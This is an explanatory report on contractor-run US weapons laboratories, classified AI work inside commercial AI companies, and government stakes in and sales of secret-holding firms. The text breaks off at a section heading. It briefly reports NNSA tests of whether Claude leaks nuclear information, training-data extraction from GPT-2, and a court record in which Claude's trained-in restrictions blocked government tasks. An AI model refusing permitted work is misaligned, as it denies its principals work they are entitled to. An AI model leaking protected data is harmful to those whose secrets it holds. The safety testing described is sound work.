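The US government has owned Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, since 1943, and three operators have run it in that time. The laboratory is government-owned, contractor-operated, which means the state owns the site and a private company or university runs it under contract. The government has directed weapons research there for more than eighty years without needing shares in any of the operators.

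### What each side owns and decides

The Army wrote the first management-and-operating contracts during the Manhattan Project, because universities and companies could recruit scientists more easily than it could. Congress adopted the model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts*. NNSA, which maintains US nuclear warheads, now uses these contracts at eight sites. Three are weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Livermore in California, and Sandia, which is mainly in New Mexico.

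The government owns the land, buildings and equipment at Los Alamos, and has unlimited rights in most of the data the staff produce. The operator can usually take title to inventions with civilian uses and license them to companies, but the government can use them free of charge. Nobody can patent an invention that is useful only in a nuclear weapon.

The operator employs the staff, but the Energy Department decides who gets a clearance. NNSA sets the programme and, according to the National Academies, oversees the work from an office at each laboratory. It also grades the operator every year. In NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), Triad National Security, the current operator of Los Alamos, earned 89 percent of its performance-based award fee. The grades covered areas ranging from plutonium cores to leadership. Construction scored only 75 percent because many projects were late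 and over budget.

The department can also change the rules for every laboratory at once. *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the department had revised its requirements for daily operations across the whole complex that August. It consulted laboratory leaders first but did not have to wait for any contract to expire.

Triad, which runs Los Alamos, earned $50.4 million of a possible $52.9 million in fiscal 2024 (Robbins, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*, 2024). About $25 million of that was fixed, and the rest depended on its grade. The most Triad could earn was about 1.3 percent of the laboratory's 2022 budget of $4 billion (Texas A&M University, *Feds Extend Management Contract For Los Alamos National Lab*, 2022). At Sandia, NNSA's *Modification 0229* (2024) set a fixed fee of $13.05 million on an estimated $1.45 billion of work for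 outside sponsors, or 0.9 percent.

The fees are low partly because the operator takes little financial risk. The government reimburses allowable costs and covers claims from a nuclear accident. Under federal fee rules reproduced by the legal website Chan Robles, officials do not count risks that the government covers when they calculate the contractor's fee. An operator that performs badly can lose its fee and eventually its contract, but not the laboratory, which the government owns.

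### Six changes of operator

The three weapons laboratories have changed operators six times between them.

| Laboratory | Operator | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | University of California | 1943–2006 |
| Los Alamos | Los Alamos National Security (the university, Bechtel and others) | 2006–2018 |
| Los Alamos | Triad (Battelle, the university and Texas A&M) | From 2018; contract ends October 2028 |
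| Livermore | University of California | 1952–2007 |
| Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security (Bechtel, the university and others) | From 2007; contract ends September 2031 |
| Sandia | University of California, as part of Los Alamos | 1945–1949 |
| Sandia | Western Electric, part of AT&T | 1949–1993 |
| Sandia | Martin Marietta, later Lockheed Martin | 1993–2017 |
| Sandia | Honeywell | From 2017; contract ends April 2027 |

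The largest change came at Los Alamos in 2006. After a series of security and management failures, the government had opened the contract to competition and awarded it to a new operator in December 2005. The University of California kept a share of the work in partnership with engineering companies that expected a profit. The maximum annual fee rose from less than $10 million to more than $70 million. Staff left the university's pension scheme for plans sponsored by the new operator, and new recruits got retirement savings accounts instead of a guaranteed pension. The university had signed the old contract itself, whereas the new operator was a limited liability company, which gave its owners some protection from claims.

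Livermore went through much the same change a year later. In 2008 it laid off more than 400 permanent staff, partly because private management had raised its costs. Its operator earned about $46.6 million in fiscal 2025, according to *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, by the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs.

In February 2014 a drum of waste packed by Los Alamos staff burst in an underground repository and released radiation. NNSA's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, the public record of the contract, lists a notice that cut the operator's fixed fee for that year and took back an extension it had already earned. The laboratory returned to non-profit management when Triad took over in November 2018. Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win* reports that a University of California executive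 said removing the profit motive had been key to the winning bid.

AT&T ran Sandia for 44 years without a fee, then chose not to renew. Martin Marietta took over in 1993 and merged with Lockheed two years later. Lockheed Martin lost the 2016 competition for the contract to Honeywell, according to GovCon Wire's *Honeywell Subsidiary Lands Potential $2.6B Sandia Labs Mgmt Contract* (2016).

After every handover, the government still owned the site, the laboratory still worked on nuclear weapons, and the same information was still secret. Most staff below senior management kept their jobs and clearances. The government's plans also extend far beyond the contracts. Triad has helped draw up a schedule for making plutonium cores until fiscal 2050, 22 years after its contract ends. In May 2026, NNSA approved a 15-year expansion of Sandia, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wrap Up* (2026), although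 Honeywell's contract had less than a year left.

This continuity doesn't prove that secrecy keeps the state in control. Officials changed operators to get better or cheaper management, and nobody was trying to return weapons research to private hands.

### Why the state has stayed

The Berkeley and Livermore laboratories were once the same institution. The Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley worked secretly on separating uranium during the Second World War, and it opened Livermore as a branch in 1952. The two split in 1971. Livermore still designs warheads, while Berkeley does open research in subjects such as physics, biology and energy.

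Berkeley's wartime secrecy ended, but the government kept paying for the laboratory. The government still owns most of the buildings and equipment, although the University of California owns the land. The university's contract to run the laboratory lasts until May 2030, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026).

Permanent state ownership doesn't require secret work. The government also owns Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago that was never a weapons site. Universities Research Association, one of the current operator's two members, has helped to run it since 1967, and the operator's contract could last until 2044.

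The government has also sold a site where the work had been secret. The Pinellas Plant in Florida made neutron generators, the components that help start a warhead's chain reaction. The Energy Department stopped weapons production there in 1994 and sold the plant to a local public body the following year. The department moved the work to Sandia, and detailed warhead designs remained classified after the sale, whereas secrecy at Berkeley ended while the state still owned the laboratory.

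Continuing need for the work explains these cases better than secrecy does. The government keeps the sites that provide warheads and particle physics because it still wants both, and it sold a factory in Florida after it no longer needed a separate one there.

Los Alamos and Fermilab would also be hard for a private owner to take over because they would lose nearly all their income without federal money. No private customer can buy a warhead, and hardly any company would pay for a particle accelerator that may never lead to a product. Uranium enrichment did have commercial customers, and the government sold that business in 1998.

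Contamination is a weaker explanation. Few buyers would want responsibility for the plutonium waste at Los Alamos, but a government can keep that responsibility without running the research. The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 Environmental Management, Los Alamos Field Office Fee Determination Scorecard* shows that a separate contractor already cleans up the older waste there. At Pinellas, the department sold the buildings and kept responsibility for treating polluted groundwater. Contamination can keep the government involved with a site for decades, but it doesn't explain who decides what scientists study.

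Secrecy still gives the government powers at Livermore that it doesn't have at Berkeley. Federal officials choose which large projects to fund at Berkeley, but its scientists can publish most of their results and share them with foreign colleagues. At Livermore, the government also controls who may see the weapons work and what the scientists may publish, and it could keep that control even if it sold the buildings.

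### How much competition limits the state

The government can replace an operator by opening the contract to competition, but it rarely does. Livermore's 2007 contract attracted three bids, according to the contracts database HigherGov, and NNSA has since extended it without another competition. NNSA's tentative schedule puts the next competitions for Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos in fiscal 2032, 2036 and 2038. If NNSA keeps to those dates and the energy secretary approves the necessary extensions, each operator will have gone about two decades or more without facing a rival bid.

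Open-science laboratories can go just as long without a full competition. The last one for Argonne, near Chicago, was in 2006. Bennet (2026), in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*, reported another five-year contract for the University of Chicago's company, which will now run the laboratory until 2031. Secrecy may reduce the number of bidders at weapons sites, but it can't be the main reason that competitions are rare.

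When competitions do happen, familiar organizations often win. Battelle, a non-profit research organization based in Ohio, was an operator or partner at seven of the sixteen contractor-run national laboratories on the department's July 2026 list. Honeywell had a role at three of NNSA's eight sites. These organizations have an advantage over newcomers because they know the rules and already employ people with clearances.

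The operators' performance grades are also very similar. Seven of NNSA's eight operators earned between 89 and 92 percent of their award fees in fiscal 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*, which gave no percentage for the eighth. They may all be good at the work, or officials may be reluctant to give low grades to companies they can't easily replace.

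An operator's power comes from knowing more about the site than its supervisors do. In its 2025 report on Los Alamos, NNSA complained that Triad had been slow to tell local officials about drone incursions, an impaired security officer and unplanned releases that it had to report to the state's environmental regulator. NNSA also said it could not consistently rely on Triad's system for checking its own performance. Officials can give an operator orders but may not find out promptly whether it has followed them.

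That dependence limits how well the government can supervise the work, but the government still has the right to direct it. Rival bidders may offer different managers or lower costs, but they all bid to run the same programme under the same secrecy rules. If none were acceptable, the government could run the laboratory itself, much as Britain did when it took back its Atomic Weapons Establishment in 2021.

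### An AI laboratory on the same terms

Under this system, the government would own an AI laboratory's computers, model weights, training code and data. A contractor would employ the researchers, while officials would decide which models to build and who could use them. Some proposals for a central national AI project would need a system like this.

Some of the infrastructure for classified AI research already exists at the weapons laboratories. Triad, the contractor that runs Los Alamos, moved the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, which is used for AI, to classified work in fiscal 2025. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports plans for two more machines. Private companies supply the equipment, but the government decides what to run on it.

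Few organizations would be well placed to bid to run a frontier AI laboratory. The leading AI companies know how to train the models, but one that won the contract would see secret methods that could help its commercial products. Battelle, Honeywell and the universities have run secret sites but not built the leading commercial models. The most likely bidder would be a partnership between an AI company and an experienced operator. Officials would have to check the partnership's foreign investors and limit what its staff could take back to the AI company.

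The fee might not attract an AI company that could own a successful model instead. At the Los Alamos rate, a laboratory that spent $10 billion a year would earn its operator at most about $130 million. The government would reimburse the operator's costs, but the operator could not sell the model or offer researchers shares in future profits. A company with paying customers would have little reason to give them up for such a contract unless the government forced it to or it was running out of money.

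An AI laboratory would also be easier to sell than Los Alamos. Its data centres would have no plutonium waste, and many companies could use the computers for ordinary business. But if the armed forces came to depend on its models, the government would have the same reason to keep it as it has to keep Livermore. Even if the government sold the laboratory, it could wipe the machines first and keep the weights and training methods classified, so the buyer would get the computers without the right to run the models built on them.

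## Keeping classified work separate inside commercial AI companies

The leading AI companies already do classified work for the US government without classifying everything they do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have put models on classified networks while selling much the same models to the public. Defence contractors have long kept secret and commercial work separate. Boeing, for example, builds airliners in some buildings and secret aircraft in others. This separation is harder for an AI company because the same model weights may serve both government and commercial customers.

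### Clearing a company

A company can apply for a facility clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors it for work that involves classified information. The company then signs a security agreement and accepts the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, the rulebook for contractors, which became a federal regulation in 2021. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants most of these clearances and inspects the companies that hold them.

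The company's most senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for detecting insider threats must all hold personal clearances as high as the company's own. The chair of the board usually must too. The board can formally exclude its other members from classified information. Those members then don't need to be vetted, but they remain responsible for a business they cannot fully examine.

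A company with a facility clearance can still do unclassified work. Each classified contract comes with a specification that lists the classified parts of the work, their classification level and the guides employees must follow. Employees do the classified work in rooms with government-approved locks and alarms, on computers cut off from the internet. Some cleared companies keep no classified material on their own premises because their staff do all the classified work at government sites.

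A company can also put the work in a subsidiary and bar the parent from seeing classified information. The Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts with Google and OpenAI went to their subsidiaries, Google Public Sector and OpenAI Public Sector, though that alone doesn't show how much the parents' staff may see.

### What foreign owners give up

A company that wants a clearance must also report its foreign ties, including any foreign investor with 5 percent or more of a class of its shares, foreign directors, and large foreign debts or sales. If officials see a risk, they choose a remedy based on how much power the investor has over the company.

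| Remedy | When officials use it | What the foreign shareholder loses |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor cannot put anyone on the board | Any access to classified information |
| Security control agreement | The investor can choose a director but does not control the company | Its director's access to secrets; the company must also add a cleared American outsider to the board |
| Special security agreement | The investor controls the company | Its majority on the board, because cleared outsiders must outnumber its own directors |
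| Proxy agreement | The investor controls the company and officials want it kept further away | Nearly all its votes, which pass to cleared Americans |

Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps some influence over the business, so officials may require a separate finding before the company can access Top Secret or other especially sensitive material. The American subsidiary of the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems operates under such an agreement. Under a proxy agreement, the owner collects the profits and must consent to a few large decisions, such as selling or dissolving the company, but the proxy holders run it. A voting trust goes slightly further by giving trustees legal title to the shares.

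AI companies have raised a great deal of money abroad, mostly from investors whose stakes would call for only the mildest remedy, a board resolution. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. That is above the reporting threshold, but officials might accept a board resolution because an American non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors.

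American shareholders keep their votes under all of these remedies. But unless they have both a clearance and a need to know, they can't read the secret contracts either, so they have to trust the cleared directors' judgement of those contracts.

A company can avoid the remedies by giving up its classified work and its clearance, but it must return or destroy any classified material it holds, and its formerly cleared staff must still keep the secrets they learned.

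### Models on secret networks

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give away dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that the tests took place in a top secret environment. In November 2024 Anthropic began offering Claude to intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. In 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models only for national security customers, which were less likely to refuse to work with classified material.

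The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis of tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a military model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

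In May 2026 the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements. According to Choo, they cover networks that carry secret and top secret information, and the suppliers are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

OpenAI has published the most about its terms. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new official name, describes the deal the two sides reached in late February. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps control of the software that screens their use, and it did not agree to supply models without safety training. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI also said it could verify for itself that the Pentagon was respecting its limits, which include a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. But only cleared employees can see what happens on a secret network, so the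 rest of the company and the public must take those employees' word for it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred the use of Claude for autonomous killing in war and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. According to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. The company refused the day before the deadline. On 3 March he determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

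That period ended on 2 September. Eight days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90 percent of the work had moved to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quoted him as saying the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

Anthropic challenged the decision and lost by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on 25 September 2026. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude itself and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority thought these facts gave the Pentagon enough reason to doubt that Claude would work as it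 intended. They rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because the company had lost the business for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

A federal court in California had ruled for Anthropic over a parallel designation under another law. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

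The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon exposed a weakness, unrelated to leaks, in the boundary between commercial and classified work. Anthropic's commercial training shaped how Claude behaved on secret networks, which gave the Pentagon a reason to care how the company trained its ordinary models. The Pentagon responded by changing suppliers. Anthropic lost its classified business but kept its models and control over their training.

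### The White House testing framework

The June 2026 executive order that set up classified tests of hacking ability also called for a voluntary framework under which the government could review powerful models before release. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after hearing from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a draft, but declined to publish it.

People briefed at the White House described parts of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The government gets 30 days to review a model before release. During that time the company must store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. A company that released such a model every two months would have one under these restrictions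 for about half the year.

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported in early August that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework's text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued four agencies for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority behind the framework (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The first release, in mid-September, ran to 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of it redacted.

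The group then narrowed its request, and on 30 October the government refused that too. It had found 30 records, with 60 pages between them, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index:

- the framework, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government identified as the record of its legal authority;
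- 28 messages to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" that could use a model before its release.

The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security. That exemption covers only properly classified information, so either the August report was mistaken or officials classified the text later. The 2009 order on classification allows officials to classify a document even after someone has requested it. They also used the exemption to withhold the names of the trusted partners, which came from customer lists that companies had given them. If a company volunteers its customer list, officials may therefore treat part of it as a national secret. As of early November, no court had ruled on these grounds for withholding.

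Some secrecy is easy to justify, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that argument in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), but he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works." Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework's release. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether a company that calls its participation voluntary had a real choice.

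### Weights trained on secret data

A model can answer questions about secret files without being trained on them. Software finds the relevant files and adds them to the model's input, which leaves the weights unchanged. Microsoft took this approach in May 2024 when it put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated top secret cloud. Officials could later erase the files and the records of the conversations, and the model would contain no secrets.

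Training a model on classified files would change its weights. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text, word for word, by prompting GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A model trained on classified files might likewise repeat parts of them to anyone who could prompt it. Deleting the files afterwards would not change the weights, so the only dependable remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the training.

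The 2009 order does not mention model weights, but it defines information "regardless of its physical form", so it could easily cover them. If officials applied the rules for derivative classification, a model trained on a million reports due for release in 2036 and one due in 2050 would be secret until 2050. If the training data included a single page of Restricted Data, the model would have no release date. Reviewers couldn't black out the secret part of the weights and release the rest, as they can with a report.

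Officials have not applied this reasoning to commercial models. Companies train them on text from the web, which almost certainly includes some of the classified diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010 and 2011. The leak did not declassify the cables, yet the government buys these models for unclassified work. Officials would probably be stricter about a model trained on secrets that they themselves had supplied.

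Engineers can reduce the problem by leaving the original weights alone and training a small extra file, called an adapter, that adjusts the model's behaviour. One block of a large model might hold 8,192 × 8,192 weights, or about 67 million numbers. A common kind of adapter would add two thin blocks of 8,192 × 16, or 262,144 numbers in total, about 0.4 percent as many. Whatever the model learned from secret reports would be in the adapter, which could stay at the secure site. But training an adapter usually can't add as much to a model as full training can, and the company would have to train a new adapter for each new model.

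Even full training does not affect the commercial original if the company trains a copy. But the improvement would be hard to bring back into commercial products, because the company could not sell the retrained model to the public and would need official approval before training another model on text the retrained one had generated.

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing an unnamed defence official, that the Pentagon was planning to go beyond having models read classified files. Under the plan, AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data at secure sites. The Pentagon would own the data, and company employees with clearances might occasionally see it. Published rules do not settle how secret the resulting weights would be, or what a company could do with a model that combined its own work with government secrets.

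### Staff, code and computers

OpenAI's agreement provides for cleared engineers to work with the military and for cleared safety researchers to help improve its systems over time. Some of what they learn will be useful to the company's other customers. Suppose a researcher sees that a model often mixes up people in long intelligence reports. The reports are secret, but the weakness also affects lawyers and doctors who use the public version. She could suggest that her colleagues test the model on long documents, without mentioning the reports. But if the weakness appeared only in reports from one secret sensor, even that suggestion might reveal secret information.

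A company could bar cleared researchers from working on commercial models, but it would then need two research teams, and its best people might refuse to join the secret one. If it lets researchers do both classified and commercial work, it relies on each of them to judge what is safe to repeat.

Code is easier to control because it can move mostly in one direction. Engineers write it on ordinary computers, check it and copy it to the secret network. They need a security review to bring anything back. If an engineer fixes a fault on the secret side, it is often quickest to write the fix again on the open side, provided the fault itself reveals nothing secret.

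Letting secret information into commercial systems can be expensive. When it reaches an ordinary computer, a contractor must report the incident, isolate the machine and remove the information. Suppose a secret file enters the training data of a commercial model on day 10 of a 90-day run and nobody notices until day 60. The company could return to the copy of the model it saved on day 9, but it would lose about 50 days of training on some of the world's most expensive computers.

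A company's secure computers also limit how much secret work it can do. A small secure site is enough to run a finished model or train an adapter. Training a frontier model from scratch takes a large part of a company's best equipment, and few companies could afford a second set for secret work. If the government wanted a frontier model trained on secret data throughout, the company would have to bring its main data centre, and many of the people who run it, inside the secure area.

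### Test results that a company cannot publish

Anthropic did not disclose what the nuclear tests of Claude found, and could hardly have done so, because a list of questions that Claude had answered too well would have helped a bomb-maker. But most of the engineers who had to make the model safer, like the public, lacked security clearances.

The National Nuclear Security Administration helped Anthropic make its public product safer while keeping the secret knowledge to itself. The agency drew up a list of warning signs in conversations about nuclear subjects that it could share with the company's technical staff. Anthropic used the list to build a program that separates dangerous conversations from harmless ones, and reported in August 2025 that the program was right about 96 percent of the time in early tests.

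That worked because nuclear weapons are a narrow subject and the agency knows them well. The same approach would be harder to use for tests of hacking ability, since the same knowledge can help an attacker break into a system and its owner repair it. If officials told a company only that its model had crossed a secret threshold, its engineers might not know which ability to restrict. Customers might not learn that anything had happened, and other companies could not check their own models for the same problem.

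### Whether the secret side stays small

Most of the evidence so far suggests that secrecy can stay within a small part of a company. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts were worth at most $200 million each, while OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion that year. Frontier development also remained on the commercial side. Anthropic lost its place on the classified networks in March 2026, yet by June it had two models so capable that the government restricted who could use them.

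Government users may even get worse tools. One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, which didn't allow the official to build AI agents. This is one person's estimate about the Pentagon's unclassified platform, but isolated networks are also hard to keep up to date with new products. As long as the best models come from public data and commercial research, the government has good reason to leave that work in the open and copy the results.

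Classified work would grow if that changed. Training on classified data might give a model abilities that the public version lacked, especially in breaking into computers or interpreting signals. A company that earned much of its income from such a model would move its best researchers and machines to it. The Pentagon's decision to use several suppliers makes this less likely at any single company, but it also spreads classified work across more of the industry.

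The White House framework could extend secrecy much faster, because it applies to each company's newest models rather than to a military copy. Officials have so far limited its reach by leaving out open models and encouraging companies to submit models close to release instead of early research versions, according to Axios. If a later government made the voluntary review compulsory and moved it to the start of training, only listed employees could work on a new model from then on, even at a company that had never signed a classified contract.

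## What happens to secrets when the state sells the company

In June 2026 American politicians were discussing whether the government should own part of the leading AI companies. If the government acquired shares and classified the companies' research, selling the shares later would show which of its powers had depended on ownership. Governments have sold companies that held nuclear and military secrets, and Britain has taken one back.

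### The 2026 proposals

President Trump confirmed on 5 June that his administration was considering stakes in AI companies, so that the public would become "a partner". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's Sam Altman for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which might pay its returns to American households. The company had proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in April. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) named Anthropic and xAI as other possible partners, although *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out".

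The proposed government stakes varied widely. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump gave no figure but said that he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. Moon reported on 2 July that Altman had suggested 5 percent from each leading company. At that point the proposals were still under discussion, and nobody had announced a signed agreement.

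With 5 percent of the votes, the government would lose any shareholder vote in which the other owners united against it. With 50 percent it could block most resolutions, but it still might not control OpenAI, where a non-profit foundation appoints the directors.

The government already holds small stakes in other technology companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to grant $2.013 billion to nine companies working on quantum computing, in return for shares. In 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on the board. It got more power from a single share in US Steel when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the steelmaker that year. This "golden share" gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, whatever the other shareholders want. The president can use it to stop US Steel from closing plants or moving its headquarters.

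### The sale of the United States Enrichment Corporation

In July 1998 the US government sold all its shares in the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which enriched uranium for nuclear power stations at two plants, in Kentucky and Ohio. The technology was secret, but USEC sold to about 60 customers in 14 countries. According to a U.S. House hearing, Congress had decided that the government "had no business controlling" an enterprise that sold only to private customers.

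GAO put the proceeds at about $1.9 billion, roughly $800 million more than officials had expected. USEC borrowed about $500 million of the proceeds and paid it to the Treasury, so the 100 million shares brought in roughly $14 each.

The buyers accepted unusual limits, which USEC's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1998), the prospectus for the sale, set out:

- For three years, nobody could own more than 10 percent of the votes.
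- Foreign investors together could not own more than 10 percent, with no end date.
- Foreign companies that enriched uranium could not own any shares at all.

If a shareholder broke the foreign ownership rules, the company could suspend the shareholder's votes or buy back the shares, sometimes for less than their market value. The underwriters offered 10 million shares abroad, the most the foreign limit allowed.

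USEC also needed certificates from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to operate the plants. The commission could not issue them if foreigners owned, controlled or dominated the company, or if certification would harm national security or the reliability of domestic supply. The NRC (1998) told its staff to examine foreign shareholdings before approving a transfer of the certificates. President Clinton also issued an order, reproduced in the U.S. Code (2014), that set up a committee of officials to monitor the business after the sale.

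The government kept ownership of the plants and leased them to USEC for a nominal rent. USEC promised the Treasury that it would keep both running until January 2005 unless its finances or the market deteriorated badly.

### Who kept the enrichment technology

The government gave USEC the commercial rights to AVLIS, a laser process on which the government had spent more than $1.7 billion since 1973. USEC would receive the patents when the sale closed and would pay no royalties for using them itself to enrich uranium. But a patent only lets its owner stop others from using an invention. It does not permit the owner to disclose Restricted Data, so the new shareholders could own the process without being allowed to see the classified information about it. The research also continued at Livermore, under the Energy Department's security rules.

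Secrecy even made it hard to tell who owned the technology. Another company, which had worked on laser enrichment in the 1970s, believed that AVLIS used its technology. Twelve of its patent applications were still classified in 1998. If officials ever declassified them and the Patent Office granted the patents, the company could enforce them for the next 17 years. USEC told investors that this was unlikely, and that it could probably buy licences or redesign its equipment if necessary. Investors could not check this because they could not read the applications.

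The Energy Department kept its own gas centrifuge technology. USEC turned to centrifuges after it gave up on AVLIS in 1999, and in 2002 the department agreed to let it use the government's designs. A 2006 licence allowed the company to use them commercially in return for royalties of up to $100 million. If USEC missed agreed milestones, the department could end the company's access to the technology and require it to hand over some of its rights in the project.

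The government could also classify technology from USEC's private investments. The company had acquired the commercial rights to SILEX, the Australian laser process, in fiscal 1997. In 2001, almost three years after the government had sold its last share in USEC, the energy secretary decided that some of the process was Restricted Data.

### Bankruptcy and after

USEC lost money on its old plants and could not raise enough to build a centrifuge plant. In 2009 the Energy Department declined to guarantee a $2 billion loan for the project. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014), the department still supported the work because USEC was the only company that enriched uranium with American technology, and the department held that international agreements required such uranium for national security purposes, including nuclear weapons. In 2012 and 2013 the department transferred uranium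 to USEC, partly to support the company's work on next-generation enrichment technology.

The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy. Its bondholders exchanged $530 million of debt for new debt and most of the shares, and the old shareholders kept 5 percent.

The bankruptcy court could decide who owned the company but not who could see the centrifuge designs. In May, while the case was under way, the Energy Department put its Oak Ridge laboratory in charge of the centrifuge programme, and Oak Ridge hired USEC to keep operating the machines. Later that year the department took back the Kentucky plant, having already taken back the one in Ohio.

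Centrus still works largely on centrifuges. In 2019 the Department of Energy hired it to build 16 of them to make fuel for new kinds of reactor, and it delivered the first fuel in 2023. More than 25 years after the United States sold its shares in the company, Centrus still depends on the government for access to secret technology and some of its most important business.

### QinetiQ

Britain sold most of its defence research agency but first separated the parts it considered too sensitive to sell. The agency's income was under pressure because the Ministry of Defence had cut its research budget by more than 40 percent in real terms between 1992 and 1998. The ministry first planned to privatize nearly everything. According to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), the US Defense Department objected, partly because some staff managed joint research with foreign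 laboratories. Britain then kept about a quarter of the staff, including those who did the most sensitive work, in a new public body, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The rest became a company, QinetiQ, in July 2001.

Officials also had to decide which knowledge the company could take. They and the agency's managers sorted about 148,000 records of intellectual property, most of them in about eight months. Ideas from the agency's own staff could go to QinetiQ along with the division that used them. Most material from international projects went to the public laboratory, and QinetiQ could keep information from other defence companies only if it needed the information for current ministry work. Those companies complained that the descriptions of the records were often too poor for them to check the results.

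In 2003 the ministry sold about a third of QinetiQ to the Carlyle Group, an American private equity firm. It floated the company on the London Stock Exchange in 2006 and sold its last ordinary shares in 2008, but it kept a special share. With that share it could:

- require QinetiQ to keep its advice to the ministry separate from its work for suppliers;
- protect certain assets that the armed forces needed;
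- veto contracts or other transactions that would give outsiders unacceptable influence over the company.

Before the flotation the ministry extended these powers to cover the company's owners. It could force an investor with 3 percent or more to sell if the holding threatened defence interests. It could also make an arms manufacturer, or any other investor with a serious conflict of interest, reduce its stake below 10 percent.

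QinetiQ could not compete for defence manufacturing work until April 2008. Whenever it wanted to advise the ministry and also work for a bidder, it had to propose separate teams and computer systems. It reported more than 310 possible conflicts of interest in the first five years. The ministry required separation in 43 percent of those cases and saw no conflict in 36 percent, while QinetiQ dropped the other 21 percent. Nobody independent checked whether the separation worked; the only check was by a committee of QinetiQ's own board, on which the ministry had an observer.

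The ministry was also QinetiQ's main customer. It provided 57 percent of the company's revenue in 2006, mostly without competition, and had given it a 25-year contract, worth up to £5.6 billion, to run military test ranges. The ministry has since extended that contract to 2033.

### The Atomic Weapons Establishment

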